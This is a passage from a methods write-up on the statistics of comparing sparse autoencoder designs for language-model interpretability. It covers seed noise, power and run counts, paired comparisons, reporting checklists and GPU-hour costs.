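| 9 | 1 | 0.0045 |

Three runs scored once each give a smaller error than one run scored nine times. The estimate from the single run also looks more precise than it is, because the spread of its nine scores implies a standard error of 0.003, less than a third of the true value.

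For a fixed budget, the best number of evaluations per run is

E = (evaluation SD / training SD) × √(cost of a training run / cost of an evaluation)

Chanin needed about 3 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to train an SAE on 300 million tokens, and 20 to 40 minutes for each of several evaluations. If an evaluation takes half an hour, training takes six times as long, so the best E is 0.9 × √6, or about 2. The exact choice matters little, because with 36 GPU-hours, nine runs scored twice give a standard error of 0.0040 and ten runs scored once give 0.0043.

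This assumes each run of a design gets its own evaluation seed. If all runs share one seed, they all have the same sampling error, and averaging the runs doesn't remove it.

### How often does a single run mislead?

From here on, σ is the standard deviation of one run's score, with training and evaluation noise combined. Suppose architecture A is better than B by δ on average. With one run of each, the observed gap has a standard deviation of σ√2, so B comes out ahead with probability

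Φ(−δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = σ this is Φ(−0.71), so a single pair of runs names the wrong winner 24% of the time. For δ = 2σ it does so 8% of the time. Three runs of each design lower the 24% to 11%.

Equally good designs also get different scores by chance. If four such designs are trained once each, the best and worst scores differ by about 2.1 standard deviations (σ) on average. With seven designs, they differ by 2.7σ. The gaps between encoders in Naihin and Stambler's 50-million-token Qwen3 runs imply a σ of about 1.3 percentage points for single-latent probing. At that σ, four equally good designs would typically differ by up to 2.7 points. In the 500-million-token runs on Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the encoder.

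Other fields of machine learning have had the same problem. Bouthillier and colleagues estimated σ for image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and a protein-binding task, and compared it with the gains reported in papers. The average gain was about 2σ, roughly what four equal variants would produce by chance.

They also simulated several ways of declaring a winner. Requiring a gap of 2σ between two single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs but keeping the same 2σ threshold missed about 90% of real improvements. The averages were precise enough to detect much smaller gains, but the threshold ruled them out. The threshold therefore has to shrink as the number of runs grows, as it does in a t-test.

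### How many runs per architecture?

The gap between two averages of S runs has a standard error of σ√(2/S). To be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of this (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/S), which gives

S = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

runs per architecture. That is 16 runs for δ = σ and 4 for δ = 2σ. The formula treats σ as known, but in practice the researcher estimates it from the same few runs. Adding one run per architecture roughly corrects for this and gives 17 and 5. The next table shows the power of a t-test that makes no such assumption.

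| Runs per architecture | Power for δ = σ | Power for δ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 46% |
| 5 | 29% | 79% |
| 10 | 56% | 99% |
| 17 | 81% | Nearly 100% |

The SAE papers that repeat training at all usually use three seeds, which give about 80% power only for gaps of around 3σ. Three seeds are enough to detect a large effect, but a non-significant result from them is very weak evidence that there is no difference.

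If σ is 1.3 points, as in the 50-million-token runs, detecting a true gap of 4 points takes about 3 runs per design. A gap of 2 points takes about 8, and a gap of 1 point about 28.

Bouthillier and colleagues use a different method and get 29 runs. They count A as meaningfully better if it beats B in at least 75% of runs, which for normally distributed noise means a gap of at least 0.95σ. Their number is higher mainly because they want 95% power. At 80% power, their formula gives 17 runs.

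### When should architectures share seeds and data?

A researcher can train A and B in pairs that share a seed, a data order and a set of evaluation texts. Whatever raises or lowers both scores then cancels in the gap. In this invented example, each design's scores vary a lot but the gap hardly moves:

| Pair | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.015 |
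| 3 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.015 |

Treating the six scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval of 0.013 ± 0.065 for A's lead. Using the three gaps gives 0.013 ± 0.007.

If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, ten pairs have the power of 17 unpaired runs per design. (The appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues gives the unpaired standard deviation as σ_A + σ_B, but the correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²).)

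With only three runs, pairing can widen the interval, despite their advice to pair whenever in doubt because it can't hurt. Three paired differences leave only 2 degrees of freedom, which raises the t multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing narrows the interval only if ρ is above about 0.58. With dozens of runs, their claim is nearly true.

Nobody seems to have published ρ for SAE scores, so we can only guess where pairing helps. Shared texts should help most in probing, where an easy sample is easy for every design. Any two designs can share a data order. Shared initial weights make sense for TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries of equal width, but much less for designs with different parameters. Drawing "the same" latents from two dictionaries doesn't help in autointerp, because the latents don't correspond. Chanin used seeds 0, 1 and 2 for all four Matryoshka variants, so those runs could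 supply a first estimate of ρ.

What the designs share within a pair should still change from one pair to the next. If every repeat uses the same data order, its effect is in all of them, and the runs of a design have correlated errors. With a correlation of r between runs, the variance of their mean is

σ²/S + ((S − 1)/S) × rσ²

As S grows, this variance approaches rσ² instead of zero. However many such runs are averaged, they give no more precision than 1/r independent runs, which is two runs when r = 0.5. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice, where even 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were equivalent to at most about two fully independent repeats.

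The size of that effect probably doesn't carry over to SAEs, because the largest source of noise in that study was the choice of training and test examples from small datasets, whereas SAEs train on hundreds of millions of activations. But the mechanism is the same, and most studies of SAE seeds have kept the data order fixed.

### A procedure for comparing designs

1. Run a pilot to estimate σ. Three runs of one design are too few, because the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling three runs from each of four designs narrows this to between 0.7 and 1.9 times, if the designs are about equally noisy.
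2. Before the main runs, choose the main metric and its settings, and decide how large a difference would matter. This δ should come from the use, such as the smallest gain that would justify switching to a slower design. The pilot's σ then gives the number of runs.
3. Tune every design with the same number of tries, since unequal tuning can decide the winner by itself. Then retrain the chosen configurations with new seeds and leave the tuning runs out of the averages.
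4. Train at several L0 values, with new seeds at each.
5. Calculate an interval for each gap from the training runs, not from checkpoints or repeated evaluations.
6. Report a tie as a tie.

When Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the hyperparameter search, the results varied about as much as they did with new initial weights. Ideally, every repeat of an experiment would include a new search, but 100 repeats took 1,070 hours that way and 21 hours with a single search. They consider it acceptable to search once and randomise everything else.

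Testing several L0 values, as in step 4, adds fewer runs than it might seem, because runs at different values can be pooled if A's lead is about the same at every L0. With five values and three seeds each, or 15 runs per design, the average lead then has a standard error of 0.37σ, and the experiment has 74% power to detect a lead of σ. Finding out whether the curves cross is harder, because detecting that the lead changes by δ between two L0 values takes twice as many runs at each value as detecting a lead of δ at one of them.

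Making more comparisons also requires more runs. Seven designs form 21 pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 21, which raises the requirement from 16σ²/δ² to about 30σ²/δ² runs per design. A researcher who only wants to know whether a new design beats the six existing ones needs six tests and about 24σ²/δ² runs per design.

Naihin and Stambler's three-seed experiment on Qwen3-8B illustrates steps 5 and 6. The encoder with a shared exponent clearly beats the standard encoder on single-latent probing, by 0.141 (95% interval 0.130 to 0.152). The version with separate exponents ties with the shared one, since its lead of 0.005 has an interval that includes zero (−0.018 to 0.028).

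A tie means the designs are equal for practical purposes only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. Otherwise, the comparison is unresolved. With δ = 0.02, the comparison between the two new encoders is unresolved, since one could still be ahead by more than 0.02. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.013, so confirming a true lead of 0.005 would take about 66 runs of each. It makes more sense to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

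Bouthillier and colleagues recommend that results tables highlight every method that isn't significantly worse than the best one. SAE papers that put only the top score in bold could easily adopt this.

### What should a paper report?

For autointerp scores, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a Stability Check and a Minimum Reporting Checklist. To run the check, an evaluator repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one part of the pipeline, and calculates two measures. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest changing the random draw of texts, which requires the fewest resources and is often the least stable part.

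| Measure | Passes at | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ICC across latents | 0.5 or more | Scores of single latents are unreliable |
| Top-k Jaccard lift | 2 or more | The choice of top latents is close to random |

The Jaccard index is the number of latents in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. The lift is this index divided by its value for random lists. A lift of 2 is a very low threshold. Two top-10 lists drawn at random from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average, so two lists that share a single latent have a lift of about 2.5.

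The ICC threshold is more demanding, and all four scores tested by van der Ben and colleagues fall below it on both language models when the draw changes. But averages over many latents can be steady even when the ICC is low, so the standard deviation of the average score between draws is more useful for comparing architectures.

The checklist has five fields:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
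| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the evaluator chose them, such as ten from the top 100 |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model |
| Stability | The ICC, the top-k lift or both |

It has no field for the scorer model, which the study kept fixed, or for training seeds. A paper that ranks architectures should add at least the following:

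| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training runs | The number per design and the score of every run |
| Randomness | Whether a new seed changes the weights, the data order or the texts, and what the designs share |
| Evaluation | Seeds, batch size, k or N, number of latents, scorer model and software versions |
| Error bars | Whether they cover training runs, evaluations or latents |
| Sparsity | The L0 that each run reached, not just its target |
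| Tuning | The number of configurations tried for each design |
| Decision rule | The main metric, δ and the planned comparisons |

The score of every run is the most useful of these, because other researchers can pool such scores to estimate σ and ρ without training anything. Error bars are the easiest to misread, because a ± value for repeated scoring looks like one for repeated training. Hardware belongs on the list too, since Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and versions of the deep-learning library PyTorch.

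Papers that report how many latents or features recur should also give an average that doesn't depend on a threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with three seeds. They counted a true feature as recovered if some latent had a high enough cosine similarity with it. Whether a feature counted as recovered changed with the seed for 55% of the features, but the best cosine similarity, averaged over all features, changed by at most 0.0054.

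The average is therefore much better for comparing designs. But it is steady partly because gains on some features offset losses on others, so anyone who cares about a particular feature still needs the count.

### What does it cost?

Chanin's SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B took about 3 H100-hours for 300 million tokens and 12 for 1.5 billion. At those rates, training two architectures would take this many GPU-hours:

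| Plan | Total runs | 300 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Five runs each | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Five L0 values, three seeds each | 30 | 90 | 360 |
| 17 runs each | 34 | 102 | 408 |

Scoring adds to the training time. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL each take 20 to 40 minutes, so running all four adds about two hours per dictionary, which is two thirds of the training time for the short runs. Dropping a metric that won't be used for the decision frees time for more seeds. Sae-probes and the reconstruction metrics take only 5 to 15 minutes once the language model's activations are stored.

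Scoring many checkpoints is the most compute-intensive practice. It made sense for Chanin's audit, which studied how scores change during training. For a ranking, 500 of the GPU-hours that the audit used to score checkpoints would cover about 140 short runs, each scored once on a metric that takes half an hour.

### When repetition is too expensive

Larger language models and longer training can make even five runs infeasible. Researchers can then repeat only the main comparison, such as the new design against the strongest baseline at one L0, and leave the other designs unranked.

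Another option is to estimate σ from short runs and apply it to a single pair of long ones. If the estimate comes from 12 short runs across four designs, a gap between two single runs must exceed about 3.3σ to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is higher than the one for reseed noise alone because it includes training noise. This approach assumes that long runs are no noisier than short ones, which nobody has tested thoroughly. The method for predicting stability from one run doesn't help here because it predicts which latents will recur, not how much a score will vary.

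A third option is to compare the designs on short runs and confirm the result with one long run of each. For two designs, five short runs and one long run of each take 54 GPU-hours, less than half the 120 needed for five long runs of each. But one long run of each is a weak check, because if the designs are equally good at full length, the winner of the short runs will still do better in the long runs half the time.

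Small-scale results also don't always hold at larger scales. Naihin and Stambler tried setting their encoder's starting scale based on the typical length of the activations. On Qwen models, this helped at 5 million tokens but reduced explained variance at 50 million or more. Running more seeds at 5 million tokens would only have increased confidence in the wrong choice.

Their main result did hold in a single pair of SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, where the shared-exponent encoder led the standard one by 7.2 points on single-latent probing, about half its average lead at 500 million tokens. Chanin also warns that the 300-million-token runs may not have converged, so the order of the four Matryoshka variants could change with more training.

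Running the short comparison at two lengths, such as 100 and 300 million tokens, gives some warning that a lead may not survive longer training. If the lead holds or grows, we can reasonably expect it to survive. If it shrinks, only the single long runs are relevant evidence, and the paper should report both scores without naming a winner unless the gap between them is very large.
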